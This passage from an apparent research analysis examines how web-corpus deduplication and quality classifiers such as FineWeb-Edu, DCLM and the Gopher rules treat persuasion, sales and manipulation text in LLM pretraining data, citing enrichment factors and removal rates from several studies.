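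A crude forum thread left open can stay online longer than an expensive sales page, and so may appear more often in the raw crawl. FineWeb leaves these extra copies in place. RefinedWeb reduces them by removing URLs it has already kept from an earlier part of the crawl.

Some projects choose which copy to keep instead of picking one at random. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a corpus built by keeping the most recent copy. Fewer than 20% of its pages from around 2020 remained after deduplication. If a site has softened its advice or added a warning, this method favours the newer version, as long as the two are similar enough to count as duplicates.

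### Repeating pages on purpose

*FineWeb2* deduplicates across all snapshots but records how many copies each page had. It then measures how often its quality filters reject pages with different numbers of copies. In French and most of the other languages checked, the rejection rate was high for pages with very few or very many copies, and lowest in between. Pages with the number of copies that had the lowest rejection rate get a weight of 10, so they appear ten times in training. Pages with numbers of copies that had above-average rejection rates get a weight of 1.

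*Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a collection of European Portuguese text, also gives more weight to pages with more copies. It limits the weight of very large clusters of copies because they usually contain spam or boilerplate.

If a developer applied this method to English, a self-help article with a moderate number of copies could appear up to ten times, while a seduction thread that the crawler captured only once would probably appear once. A mass-posted fraud template would get little extra weight. This would favour polished text much more than FineWeb's random choice does, though an old thread with many captures could also benefit.

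Wang and colleagues instead keep more copies of rare or short passages and fewer of frequent or long ones. This method gave the best overall results in their tests on FineWeb-Edu. It also replaces dates, prices and other numbers with placeholders before looking for matches, so scam messages that differ only in the amount and the deadline would count as duplicates.

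## Classifiers that score educational value or likeness to good text

FineWeb-Edu's classifier removed about 91% of the text that reached it, while FineWeb's deduplication removed 44% and its last round of surface rules removed 25%. The classifier is also the only filter in the four corpora that could in principle detect what a page encourages its readers to do, because its scores come from a language model and depend on the text's meaning.

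### FineWeb-Edu's prompt

Penedo and colleagues had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a language model made by Meta, score 460,000 random FineWeb pages from an early 2024 snapshot. The published prompt tells Llama to judge how useful a page would be for teaching schoolchildren, and to add up to five points:

- one point if the page has some basic information on an educational topic, even if it also has advertisements and promotional material;
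- a second if it covers something relevant to education but doesn't match school standards closely, for example because it is superficial or badly organised;
- a third if it is appropriate for educational use, coherent, and introduces ideas from the school curriculum, as a basic tutorial might;
- a fourth if it resembles a textbook chapter, with a clear style and little irrelevant material;
- a fifth if it is outstanding and contains nothing non-educational.

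Llama outputs a justification of up to 100 words, followed by the total score. Hugging Face focused the prompt on school-level knowledge to avoid favouring highly technical pages, such as research paper abstracts.

A page can include promotional material and still get the first point, and the third point allows some extraneous information. Promotion adds no points, though, so a sales page gets points only for what it teaches. A page that sells a speed-reading course might get one or two points for explaining how the eye moves along a line.

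The prompt has no condition about honesty or harm. The closest it comes is the phrase "appropriate for educational use" in the third point, and Llama could reasonably deny that point to a guide to isolating one's girlfriend. Pages need three points to get into FineWeb-Edu, so this could keep the guide out. How often Llama denies the point for this reason is unknown.

### From Llama's scores to a filter

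Running Llama on all of FineWeb would have cost too much, so Hugging Face trained a much smaller model to predict its scores. An embedding model turns each page into a list of numbers that reflect its meaning, and a linear regression calculates a score from those numbers. Penedo and colleagues trained the regression on 410,000 of Llama's scores and tested it on the other 50,000. Scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 hours of computing on H100 chips.

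With a cut-off of 3, the classifier had an F1 score of 82%. If its precision and recall were equal, Llama would have scored about 18% of the pages it kept below 3, and it would miss about 18% of the pages that Llama had scored 3 or higher. The test treated Llama's scores as correct, so the F1 score measures agreement with Llama, not how educational the pages are.

Hugging Face rounded the scores to whole numbers before applying the cut-off, so a page with 2.5 points passes.

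The embedding model is also limited to 512 tokens, or roughly 380 words, according to *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, so the classifier presumably judges a longer page by its opening. If so, an article that starts with a textbook account of why people return favours, then spends 1,500 words on exploiting this, would be scored on the textbook account. The score for a forum thread would come from its first few posts, even if the best explanation is in the tenth reply.

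### Educational value or encyclopedic style

The classifier might still give a page a higher score for its writing style, which would help polished manipulation text. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* tested this on 100,000 FineWeb pages. The researchers had a language model rewrite each page in the style of Wikipedia without adding or removing facts, then scored both versions.

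Rewriting raised the average FineWeb-Edu score from 1.19 to 1.49, with increases in all 26 subject areas that the researchers compared. About 6% of the rewritten pages newly reached the cut-off (the paper's abstract gives 7%), which is a lot for a filter that keeps about 9% of its input. A customer's chatty note about a cup of tea with chocolate chips went from 0.52 to 2.76, enough to pass once rounded. The original said "this is one of the most perfect cups of teas I've had", and the new version described how "a user" had prepared one.

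They also asked students to score 100 pages using the same prompt, with three students per page. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those from a newer version of Llama. The researchers had picked pages on which rewriting changed the classifier's score the most, so the gap could be smaller on ordinary pages. Still, the tendency to score encyclopedic prose generously seems to come partly from Llama itself.

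A change of style could determine whether a manipulation playbook passes the filter. "Text her less when she texts you more" would probably score close to zero. "Intermittent reinforcement is a pattern in which one partner alternates between affection and withdrawal" sounds like a psychology textbook, and a reader could learn much the same tactic from it. An article in this style would need to score only about a point and a half above the average FineWeb page to pass.

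### Comparing pages with a reference text

Most other quality classifiers learn from examples of good text instead of ratings. A developer collects reference documents, adds an equal number of random web pages, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. The pages that look most like the reference documents get the highest scores.

GPT-3's developers used this method, with Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit as the reference text. They also selected pages partly at random, with better odds for higher scores, so a low-scoring page could still get in. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) lists several models and datasets that used the method after GPT-3. Meta's first LLaMA model used Wikipedia as its reference text, while Google's GLaM and PaLM and the RedPajama dataset used Wikipedia and books. *AboutMe* later tested classifiers of this type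 on the websites of people in many occupations, including marketing and sales.

DCLM uses a very different reference text. According to *SmolLM2* (Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues, 2025), it combines OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers for training chatbots, with high-scoring posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The classifier uses fastText, the program that RefinedWeb and FineWeb use to identify languages, and bases its scores on single words and pairs of neighbouring words.

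The reference text for DCLM therefore consists of patient answers to people's questions, written partly by chatbots and partly by Reddit users. Both sources are less formal than an encyclopedia, so a forum post can score well if it explains something, and slang lowers the score less than it would if the reference text were Wikipedia. But the classifier uses only short word patterns, so it cannot distinguish an explanation of how credit cards work from an explanation of how to trick a pensioner into handing over her card.

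### Why common kinds of text lose

These classifiers differ from perplexity filters in one important way. Nait Saada and colleagues show that an ideal classifier, trained on equal amounts of both kinds of text, gives a page *x* the score

*s*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) / [*p*(*x*) + *q*(*x*)]

where *p*(*x*) is the probability of the page in the reference text and *q*(*x*) its probability in ordinary web text. The ranking depends only on the ratio *p*/*q*. A perplexity filter trained on the reference text depends only on *p*.

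Suppose that shop descriptions make up 2% of a reference text and 10% of the web, while patient answers to strangers' questions make up 1% of the reference text and 0.1% of the web. A perplexity filter would rank the shop descriptions higher because they are more common in the reference text. The classifier gives the shop descriptions a score of 2/(2 + 10), or 0.17, and the answers a score of 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.91. Sales copy scores low because it is more common on the web than in the reference text.

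Nait Saada and colleagues found that this has a strange consequence, which is that stricter filtering can make a model worse at predicting the reference text the classifier was trained to recognize. They trained a classifier on each of five reference texts, used it to filter a web dataset more and more strictly, and trained models with 350 million parameters on the results. Stricter filtering generally improved the models' answers on ARC-Easy, a test of school science. But for four of the five reference texts, including one that combined the two kinds of source behind DCLM, the models' predictions of the reference text improved up to a point and then got worse. For two reference texts other than that combination, the strictest filters left the models worse at predicting the text than models trained on unfiltered pages.

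To find out why, the researchers divided one reference text into ten parts by the classifier's score. As filtering became stricter, models kept improving on the highest-scoring tenth and became much worse on the lowest-scoring tenth. The classifier had given low scores to the part of the reference text that looked like the ordinary web. According to the summary of *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* published by ICML, a machine-learning conference, the method unintentionally filters out part of the text it is meant to imitate.

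The researchers also put the scores to a stricter test of quality. A model trained on cleaner pages should do better even on messy ones, because clean text is easier to learn from. This held when they mixed clean and deliberately damaged documents, but not when they used pages sorted by a quality classifier. They concluded that such scores are closer to a measure of style or subject. A high score for a persuasion article would therefore mean that it looks unlike most web pages and somewhat like the reference text, which is weak evidence that it is good or honest.

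### The specimens under both classifiers

No one has scored the six invented pages, and the features listed for them aren't enough to calculate a score. The estimates below are inferences from FineWeb-Edu's prompt and DCLM's reference text.

| Specimen | Likely FineWeb-Edu score | Reason | Likely DCLM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales letter | 0 to 1, fails | Teaches little apart from the product | Low, because advertising is common on the web |
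| Self-help article on influence | 2, with some chance of 3 | Explains some psychology, but isn't school material | Fairly high, because it explains things to "you" |
| Forum thread on seduction tactics | 0 to 1, fails | Incoherent as a lesson, and unsuitable for schools | Middling, higher if the posts are long explanations |
| "Dark psychology" list article | 1 to 2, fails | A superficial overview | Fairly high, because chatbots often answer in numbered lists |
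| Fraud message template | 0, fails | Contains no lesson | Low to middling |
| Charity page on coercive control | 2 to 3, borderline | Clear and informative, but partly about sexual violence | Fairly high |

A classifier like GPT-3's would probably give the same result as a Wikipedia-trained perplexity filter on most of these pages. The self-help article could do better with the classifier, because its training examples include pages linked from Reddit, where people share magazine articles.

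The "dark psychology" article could gain a point in FineWeb-Edu by defining each tactic before listing it. If Llama applies the prompt's school level literally, the charity's page could lose a point because its frank account of sexual coercion isn't appropriate for a ten-year-old, however useful it is to an adult. C4's word list also penalises the page for its frankness, although Llama at least scores the whole text.

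If someone rewrote the charity's page as advice for abusers, Llama would probably score the two versions differently. The smaller model is less likely to do so. Both versions use nearly the same words about the same subject, so their embeddings may be close together, and the regression can separate them only if it learned to do so from Llama's scores. Few of the 410,000 training pages can have been of this kind.

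### Sorting the web by topic and format

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) used a tool called WebOrganizer to sort a large web corpus by topic and by format, then measured how two quality classifiers changed each category's share. The categories are broad and don't include one for manipulation, but this is the closest published work to a count of persuasion text before and after a quality filter.

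Each page gets one of 24 topics, such as health or politics, and one of 24 formats, such as product page or tutorial. To design the categories, the researchers looked at existing web directories, had a large language model sort sample pages, and revised the definitions where the model's sorting was unreliable. For example, they merged comment sections with discussion forums because the model couldn't reliably tell them apart.

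Labelling every page with the large model, Llama-3.1-405B, would have been too expensive, so the team trained two small classifiers to reproduce its labels, first on a million labels from a cheaper model and then on 80,000 from the large one. On pages that the large model labelled with fairly high confidence, the small classifiers matched its topic label 93.5% of the time and its format label 91.8% of the time. In the worst format category, agreement fell to 80.5%.

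Wettig and colleagues started with 1.6 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and applied RefinedWeb's rules and then deduplication, which left 200 billion. They skipped RefinedWeb's ban on curated sites such as Wikipedia, so the forum pages may include Reddit threads. The surface rules removed some pages before the count began, including many that resemble the sales letter with its headings in capitals. The results therefore show only the additional effect of the quality classifiers.

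For each classifier, the team kept the highest-scoring pages until they had 30 billion tokens, or 15% of the corpus. FineWeb-Edu's cut-off score of 3 is stricter and keeps about 9% of FineWeb, so the factors below don't describe the published FineWeb-Edu dataset exactly. A stricter cut-off would probably push most of the factors further from 1.

| Category | Share of tokens before | Enrichment factor, FineWeb-Edu classifier | Enrichment factor, DCLM classifier |
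|---|---|---|---|
| *Formats* | | | |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Spam and ads | 2.2% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Tutorials | 3.6% | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| List articles | 3.1% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| *Topics* | | | |
| Social Life | 4.8% | 0.3 | 0.9 |
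| Finance and Business | 7.5% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Health | 6.5% | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Adult | 1.1% | 0.0 | 1.2 |

Social Life covers family, friends and relationships, and Finance and Business includes marketing. Knowledge articles are neutral, objective pages from moderated or reputable sources.

The survival rate for each type of text is the factor by which its share changed, multiplied by the 15% of all text that was kept. The DCLM classifier kept about 4% of the text on product pages and 22% of the text in comment sections and forums. The FineWeb-Edu classifier kept about 28% of tutorial text, nearly doubling its share.

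### Polish is the wrong dividing line

These results contradict the simple version of the hypothesis, that the filters keep polished persuasion and drop crude talk, which would raise the share of product pages and lower that of forums. Product pages, many of which have professional copy, lose more than half of their share under FineWeb-Edu's classifier and about three quarters under DCLM's. The share of comment sections and forums falls by half under FineWeb-Edu's classifier but rises by half under DCLM's. DCLM's classifier also slightly raises the share of adult pages.

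Whether a page explains something predicts the outcome better. Both classifiers favour tutorials and question-and-answer forums, even though these forums can be as informal as any other, and both penalise pages that mainly sell. This pattern is less reassuring for manipulation text, because the classifiers favour the how-to format, and a how-to article can teach manipulation where a sales letter only practises it.

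FineWeb-Edu's figures still fit part of the hypothesis. Its classifier reduces the share of comment sections and forums and removes nearly all adult pages. It also cuts the Social Life category to 30% of its earlier share, which would affect a polite article on influencing one's partner as much as a crude thread on the same subject.

The pick-up artists' forum seemed to lose slightly more than ordinary web text, but the FineWeb paper also reports perplexity results for eight other sources from the "manosphere", a loose group of online communities about men's grievances and dating. Two of them, the Attraction forum and the forum of the pick-up writer Roosh V, also trade seduction advice. Their perplexity rose by 24% and 18%, compared with 26% for the general sample of Common Crawl. On average, seduction forums seem to fare about as badly as the web in general.

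The results were much worse for tweets. Perplexity nearly doubled on tweets in White-aligned English, from 99 to 192, and rose from 247 to 575 on tweets in African American English. The educational filter seems to hurt performance most on very short, informal messages, and less on long forum posts, even when their content is ugly.

The category figures also treat all tutorials alike, though a tutorial on guilt-tripping your mother may score very differently from one on laying tiles. Wettig and colleagues tested how much categories explain by building datasets with the same mix of topics and formats as each classifier had produced, but with pages picked at random within each category. Models trained on the dataset that matched FineWeb-Edu's mix got 84% of the classifier's benefit on test scores, compared with only 35% for DCLM. DCLM's classifier seems to depend much more on differences between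 pages of the same kind, so its category figures are a poorer guide to how it scores any particular page.

### Estimates for a thread and a sales letter

Each example has a topic and a format, and multiplying their two factors gives a rough estimate for the combination. If the sales letter sells a course on investing, it belongs with product pages about finance. The seduction thread belongs with forum pages about social life.

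| Combination | FineWeb-Edu classifier | DCLM classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Social Life, comment sections and forums | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 |
| Finance and Business, product pages | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |

Forum talk about relationships and financial sales pages each lose at least four fifths of their share under FineWeb-Edu's classifier. Under DCLM's, the forum talk gains a third and the sales pages lose 84%, which raises the ratio of the crude text to the polished text more than eightfold. Tutorials about relationships, perhaps the closest match for a well-written seduction guide, end up with about 0.6 times their original share under FineWeb-Edu's classifier and 1.3 times under DCLM's.

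Multiplying is valid only if topic and format are independent both before and after filtering. Independence before filtering is a fair approximation. Wettig and colleagues measured the overlap between topic and format at about 0.10, on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1. They also assumed independence when they combined topics and formats in their own datasets.

Independence can't hold for every combination of categories after filtering. A filter that keeps 15% of a corpus can raise a category's share to at most 1/0.15, or 6.7, times its earlier share. Under FineWeb-Edu's classifier, science has a factor of 3.8 and knowledge articles have a factor of 4.2. Multiplying them gives an estimate of 16 for knowledge articles about science, which is impossible. The method fails for very favoured combinations and is probably safer for those in the table, but the table's figures are still only order-of-magnitude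 estimates.

### Choosing the mix on purpose

Wettig and colleagues also predicted which mix of categories would give the best scores on two tests, HellaSwag and MMLU (a broad exam of factual knowledge). They based the predictions on 512 tiny models trained on random mixes of formats and another 512 trained on mixes of topics. The predicted best mix had 5.7 times the usual share of tutorials and 3.5 times the usual share of question-and-answer forums. Product pages fell to half their usual share, and spam and ads to almost nothing. Social Life stayed close to its usual share, at 1.1 times.

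Applying this mix on top of FineWeb-Edu's classifier raised the average score on nine tests from 54.2% to 56.2%, which gives developers a reason to include even more instructional text than the classifiers already select. The method does not separate instructions for baking bread from instructions for winning an argument unfairly, except where the quality score happens to do so.

### Using two classifiers together

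Many developers combine datasets, which brings back text that one classifier would have removed. Ben Allal and colleagues compared FineWeb-Edu and DCLM as training text for SmolLM2, a small language model from Hugging Face. FineWeb-Edu gave better results on tests of school knowledge, such as MMLU (37.5 against 35.5). DCLM was better on tests of common sense, such as HellaSwag (62.3 against 60.1). A mix of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM came close to the better of the two datasets' scores on most tests.

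The enrichment factor for a mix is the weighted average of the two separate factors. If WebOrganizer's figures carry over to the published datasets, the 60/40 mix gives

- comment sections and forums: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.9
- product pages: 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.32
- tutorials: 0.6 × 1.9 + 0.4 × 1.4 = 1.7

So forum text returns almost to the share of the training mix it had after only RefinedWeb's rules and deduplication, while shop copy stays at about a third of its share at that stage.

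A developer can instead apply one classifier after the other. Grigorev (2026), in *IMU-1*, trained a small model partly on DCLM pages that also scored above 2.75 on FineWeb-Edu's scale, and raised the threshold to 3.2 later in training. Using both classifiers should remove most of the forum talk that DCLM lets through and nearly all sales copy, leaving explanatory text that is both conversational and educational.

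Su and colleagues compared the two classifiers on a snapshot from 2021, in which 11.4 million pages got a high rating from at least one of them. Only 10.1% of these pages got a high rating from both, while FineWeb-Edu's classifier alone chose 35.4% and DCLM's alone chose 54.4%. The overlap is only about twice the roughly 5% expected if the two had chosen independently at the rates Su and colleagues report elsewhere (8% and 11% of tokens).

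The two classifiers also favour different sites. Only 368 sites appear on both classifiers' lists of the 1,000 sites with the most highly rated pages. FineWeb-Edu's list has dictionaries and Britannica near the top, while DCLM's has LiveJournal, a blogging site, and Fandom, which hosts fan encyclopedias. A short alphabetical excerpt of the sites on only one list includes, for DCLM, the motivational site addicted2success.com as well as 4channel.org and 4archive.org, which carry posts from the crude forum 4chan. FineWeb-Edu's side includes adidasshoesoutletwholesale.com, so an educational classifier can give high scores to pages on a site that, judging by its name, sells shoes.

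### Rescuing and rewriting pages

Su and colleagues built Nemotron-CC to keep more text than either classifier would on its own. They scored every page with DCLM's classifier and two educational classifiers of their own, sorted the pages into 20 ranked groups by each score, and gave each page the best of its three ranks. A self-help article that scores high only on DCLM's classifier therefore counts as high quality, as does a textbook page that scores high only on an educational classifier.

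They also stopped applying surface rules and a perplexity filter to the highest-rated pages, because these older filters had removed 18% of the text that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated as good. A persuasion article with a high score is therefore no longer removed for repeated lines or headings in capitals. The older filters still apply to lower-rated pages, which would include the seduction thread if all three classifiers gave it a low score.

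Su and colleagues rewrote pages at the bottom of the ranking instead of discarding them. They had a language model paraphrase the pages in clear English "as in sentences on Wikipedia", to remove noise and errors while keeping useful information. This turned 403 billion tokens of low-quality text into 336 billion tokens of new text. A forum post that says "dont reply for 2 days, shell be all over u" could come out as "Delaying a reply for two days may increase the other person's interest."

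The rewriting model may refuse some of these pages or soften the advice, and Su and colleagues didn't check how faithful the new versions were. But if the model rewrites the pages faithfully, crude manipulation advice enters the training data as polished prose. The Wikipedia-style experiment suggests that an educational classifier would score that prose higher than the original.

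## Which site owners' pages the filters removed

Sorting pages by topic and format can't separate a life coach's advice from a plumber's, since both may write tutorials. *AboutMe* sorted websites by who runs them, including hypnotherapists, executive coaches, salespeople and estate agents. Many of these people persuade others for a living, so the study's figures are some of the closest published evidence of how different filters treat persuasive writing.

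### Ten million owners and ten filters

Many websites have an "About" page where the owners introduce themselves. The researchers found 10.3 million such sites in 24 Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2023. They used the About page to classify each site's owner, then ran the filters on one other page picked at random from the same site.

One program grouped the sites into 50 topics by the words on their About pages, and another separated 2.6 million individuals from 7.7 million organisations. A small language model picked out the roles that individuals claimed, such as teacher or mother. It found at least one role on 78% of individuals' About pages, and the study analyses the 780 roles that appear on at least 1,000 sites.

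| Filter | What it does | Example of use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-style classifier | Compares pages with Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | GPT-3 |
| Reddit-links classifier | Compares pages with those linked from Reddit | The Pile |
| Wikipedia-references classifier | Compares pages with those that Wikipedia cites | RedPajama |
| Wikipedia classifier | Compares pages with Wikipedia | Part of GPT-3's mix |
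| Wikipedia perplexity | Measures how badly a Wikipedia model predicts a page | CCNet |
| Gopher rules | Tests length, repetition, symbols and common words | RefinedWeb |
| fastText | Tests for English | RefinedWeb |
| langdetect | Tests for English | C4 |
| CLD2 | Tests for English | The Pile |
| CLD3 | Tests for English | Multilingual C4 |

Only the Gopher rules, fastText and langdetect are part of C4, RefinedWeb or FineWeb. The other results apply to corpora built with perplexity filters or older classifiers.

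### The two cut-offs

Developers set different cut-offs for the same kind of score, so the researchers tried a loose one and a strict one. The loose cut-off removes the 10% of pages with the lowest scores. If ownership made no difference, the expected removal rate for every group would be 0.10. The strict cut-off keeps only the 10% of pages with the highest scores, so the expected retention rate would be 0.10.

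The loose cut-off can't change the mix of pages much. It keeps 90% of pages, so even a group that loses none has an enrichment factor of only 1/0.9, or 1.11. The maximum is 10 with the strict cut-off, which keeps only the top tenth. Under that cut-off, the Reddit-links classifier raised news sites from 1.4% to 4.5% of pages.

Three filters don't fit this scheme. So many pages had the same score on CLD2 and langdetect that the researchers used a single cut-off for each, which removed 5.2% and 8.7% of pages respectively. The Gopher rules pass or fail each page without scoring it. They removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations' pages, or about 27.7% overall. A removal rate of 0.16 is therefore high for a classifier with the loose cut-off but very low for the Gopher rules.

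### Therapists, coaches and shops under the Gopher rules

The enrichment factors below are calculated from the published removal rates. They compare topics with all pages, and occupations with individuals' pages.

| Group | Removed by the Gopher rules | Enrichment factor |
|---|---|---|
| Counsellors | 0.16 | 1.13 |
| Hypnotherapists | 0.16 | 1.13 |
| Executive coaches | 0.17 | 1.12 |
| Jewellery designers | 0.42 | 0.78 |
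| Law firms | 0.19 | 1.12 |
| Financial services | 0.20 | 1.11 |
| Online shops | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Fashion | 0.47 | 0.73 |

Counsellors and hypnotherapists are among the occupations that lose the fewest pages, and executive coaches rank close behind. They write full paragraphs about feelings, habits and other people for readers who want to change something, and a persuasion manual could easily be written in the same style.

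Most of the difference comes from length. The word limits, mainly the 50-word minimum, caught 26% of pages from online shops and 13% of those from law firms. Shop pages also failed more often for repetition (24% against 9%) and for having too few common English words (17% against 5%). A shop page may fail because it has only a photograph, a price and a product name, with no prose. The 0.40 for shops therefore doesn't tell us much about long sales letters, which have plenty of prose and pass the same rules.

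Removal rates ranged from 0.26 for site owners in Northern Europe to 0.31 for those in Eastern Asia, a much smaller gap than the one between law and fashion.

The 2026 review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* cites the study for the claim that quality filters often systematically exclude communities and topics. "Exclude" is too strong for the Gopher results, since the filter kept 53% of pages even from fashion sites.

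### The tests for English

The fastText results are especially relevant to RefinedWeb and FineWeb because the loose cut-off, a score of 0.68, is very close to the 0.65 that both corpora require. At that cut-off, the filter removed 21% of fashion pages and 20% of pages from online shops. The researchers looked at pages from topics like these and found many lists of product names and specifications, which fastText may not classify as English.

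The chatty topic with the keywords "blog" and "like" had the highest share of pages in the top tenth of fastText's scores, at 22%. langdetect, the program C4 uses, kept 94% of that topic's pages, compared with 91% of all pages. This makes it less likely that C4's strict English test removes much informal text. However, the sample already excluded pages that fastText scored at 0.5 or below, and blogs are usually easier to read than threads full of abbreviations.

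### Salespeople, estate agents and marketers

People who sell things did worse under the classifiers. All the rates below use the loose cut-off, so chance would give 0.10.

| Group | Classifier | Removed | Enrichment factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estate agents | Reddit links | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Salespeople | Reddit links | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| Estate agents | GPT-3 style | 0.23 | 0.86 |
| Salespeople | GPT-3 style | 0.19 | 0.90 |
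| Digital marketing sites | Wikipedia | 0.16 | 0.93 |

These differences are too large to be sampling noise. The filters removed 642 of about 2,700 pages by salespeople (0.24) and about 5,000 of 20,000 by estate agents (0.25).

But these removals may have little to do with persuasion. The Reddit-links classifier removed 31% of home inspectors' pages and the GPT-3-style classifier removed 33%, the highest rate for any occupation in both cases. Home inspectors tell buyers what is wrong with a house, which is nearly the opposite of an estate agent's job, but both write about houses. The classifiers seem to give low scores to pages about houses and local services, whoever writes them. Some of the salespeople probably sell houses too.

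The Wikipedia classifier also removed a smaller share of marketers' pages than of pages from several groups who don't sell persuasion. It removed 22% of pages from cleaning and repair services, 20% of dental assistants' pages and 19% of pages by women who called themselves "mommy". Wikipedia has little text like any of these pages, and digital marketing is another subject it covers thinly.

When the researchers looked only at pages with more job-specific words than average, the occupations that a classifier already scored highly usually scored even higher, while those it scored lowest stayed where they were or fell further. A salesperson's page therefore probably wouldn't score higher for using more sales vocabulary.

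The published lists give only the ten most affected occupations for each filter, and therapists and coaches aren't on any of the lists of heavy losses. The tenth most affected occupation lost about 21% of its pages under the Reddit-links classifier and 17% under the Wikipedia classifier, so hypnotherapists and life coaches can't have lost much more than that and may have lost far less.

### Two filters trained on Wikipedia

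The perplexity filter and the Wikipedia classifier were both trained on Wikipedia, but they ranked the 50 topics differently. The rank correlation between their average scores for each topic was 0.382, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. The perplexity filter's correlation with fastText's test for English was much higher, at 0.860.

| | Wikipedia perplexity | Wikipedia classifier |
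|---|---|---|
| Topics most often in the top tenth | Law (0.24), research (0.20), churches (0.19) | Research (0.26), film (0.25), music (0.21) |
| Topics most often in the bottom tenth | Fashion (0.24), online shops (0.23), industrial equipment (0.21) | Cleaning and repair (0.22), homes (0.20), insurance and dental care (0.16) |

The classifier removed an unusually large share of pages on the topic of insurance and dental care, but the topic had one of the five best perplexity scores after the researchers allowed for page length, region and type of owner. A dentist's page explaining why patients should book a check-up does well on the perplexity filter because it is fluent, but the classifier scores it lower for being typical of the commercial web.

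A developer who replaced a perplexity filter with a classifier would probably also lose more sales copy, even with the same reference text. The classifier removed 16% of marketing pages. The perplexity filter removed at most 12%, because digital marketing isn't among the ten topics it removed most, and the tenth of those lost 12%. Salespeople and estate agents aren't among its ten most affected occupations either, and the tenth of those also lost 12%.

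(The study's appendix gives the perplexity limits as 2,225.7 or more for the best tenth and below 268.1 for the worst. These must be the wrong way round, because the researchers treat low perplexity as good everywhere else.)

The choice of reference text also affects which topics do well. One of the 50 topics has the keywords "like", "love" and "time", and is presumably mostly personal writing. With length, region and type of owner held constant, it is among the five best topics for the Reddit-links classifier and the five worst for the Wikipedia classifier. A self-help article in a warm, personal voice could do well or badly depending on which classifier a developer picked.

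### Individuals did better than organisations

Individuals' pages did as well as organisations' pages or better under nearly every filter, although the researchers had expected organisations to score higher because they can pay for editors. The Gopher rules removed slightly fewer of the individuals' pages, mainly because organisations repeated themselves more. The GPT-3-style classifier put 15% of individuals' pages in its top tenth, compared with 8% of organisations' pages.

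Individuals' pages scored higher than organisations' partly because shops and manufacturers, which score badly, are mostly organisations. But individuals also scored higher within most topics on every classifier except the Wikipedia-references one, where they scored higher in only 32% of topics.

This suggests that the filters don't reward professional polish. Pages by a hypnotherapist who writes her own website seem more likely to get through the filters than pages by a company with a marketing department, probably because she writes longer paragraphs and fewer slogans. If so, a "dark psychology" blogger who works alone has the same advantage.

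### Do these rates apply to manipulation?

Most coaches and therapists don't manipulate anyone, so the removal rates for their pages reflect a style of writing and don't show how the filters treat manipulation playbooks. If 1% of counsellors' pages were playbooks, the Gopher rules could produce the published removal rate of 16% by removing all of the playbooks and 15.2% of the honest pages, or none of the playbooks and 16.2% of the honest pages.

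The inference also depends on the filters treating a manipulative page like an honest one written in the same style. This is almost certainly true of the Gopher rules, because they only count words and symbols.

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the classifier that GPT-3 used as a quality filter. They scored about 9,900 articles from news outlets with a good record for accuracy and 7,700 from outlets with a poor one. They found no significant difference between the two sets of scores, and many unreliable articles counted as high quality. *AboutMe* later reused their version of the classifier. If it can't detect that a news site misleads its readers, it probably can't detect that a coach's site does either.

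Gururangan and colleagues also scored 12,100 exam essays by learners of English. The classifier's scores correlated only weakly with the examiners' marks, at 0.12, but varied greatly with the essay question. Essays about whether advertisements make products seem better than they are scored almost 70 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than essays about whether it is best to travel in a group. The travel question tended to draw out personal experiences. An impersonal analysis of how advertisers mislead people would presumably score well whether it was written to warn consumers or to train copywriters.

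Style had a smaller effect. In 10,000 opinion pieces from American high-school newspapers, using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points, while doubling the length raised it by 9. If the same held for web pages, the 4,500-word sales letter would gain about 20 points over the 900-word seduction thread because of its length, far more than it would lose by addressing the reader as "you". But student journalism is very different from both, so these effects may not carry over.

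In *AboutMe*, topic, region, type of owner and page length together accounted for only 4% to 12% of the variation in quality scores. Two coaches' pages can easily get very different scores, so an average for coaches can't predict the result for one manipulative page.

With these limits, the study supports the first half of the hypothesis, that polished persuasion text survives filtering. The evidence is strongest for calm advice under the Gopher rules, which both RefinedWeb and FineWeb use. It is weaker for sales talk, which the classifiers removed more often than expected by chance. Even so, with the loose cut-off they kept at least three quarters of salespeople's and estate agents' pages.

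### One filter at a time

The researchers ran each filter separately on the full sample, but developers run several in a row, and the combined removal rate can't be calculated from the separate rates alone. Online shops lost 40% of their pages to the Gopher rules and 23% to the perplexity filter's loose cut-off. Using both would remove 40% if every page that failed on perplexity also failed the rules, 54% if the failures were independent, and 63% if no page failed both. Pages with little prose probably tend to fail both, so the true figure may be near the lower end.

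The sample is also cleaner than the raw web because it contains only pages that are probably in English and come from sites whose owners introduce themselves. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that its chain of simple rules removed 76% of pages. Its length filters alone removed 40%, twice the share that failed Gopher's length rule in *AboutMe*.

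The enrichment factor of 1.13 for counsellors is therefore probably too low for a real corpus. RefinedWeb's surface rules kept about 48% of the pages that reached them. If those rules kept 84% of counsellors' pages, the enrichment factor would be 0.84/0.48, or 1.75. That is closer to an upper limit, because RefinedWeb's line corrections would remove some counsellors' pages that the Gopher rules had passed.

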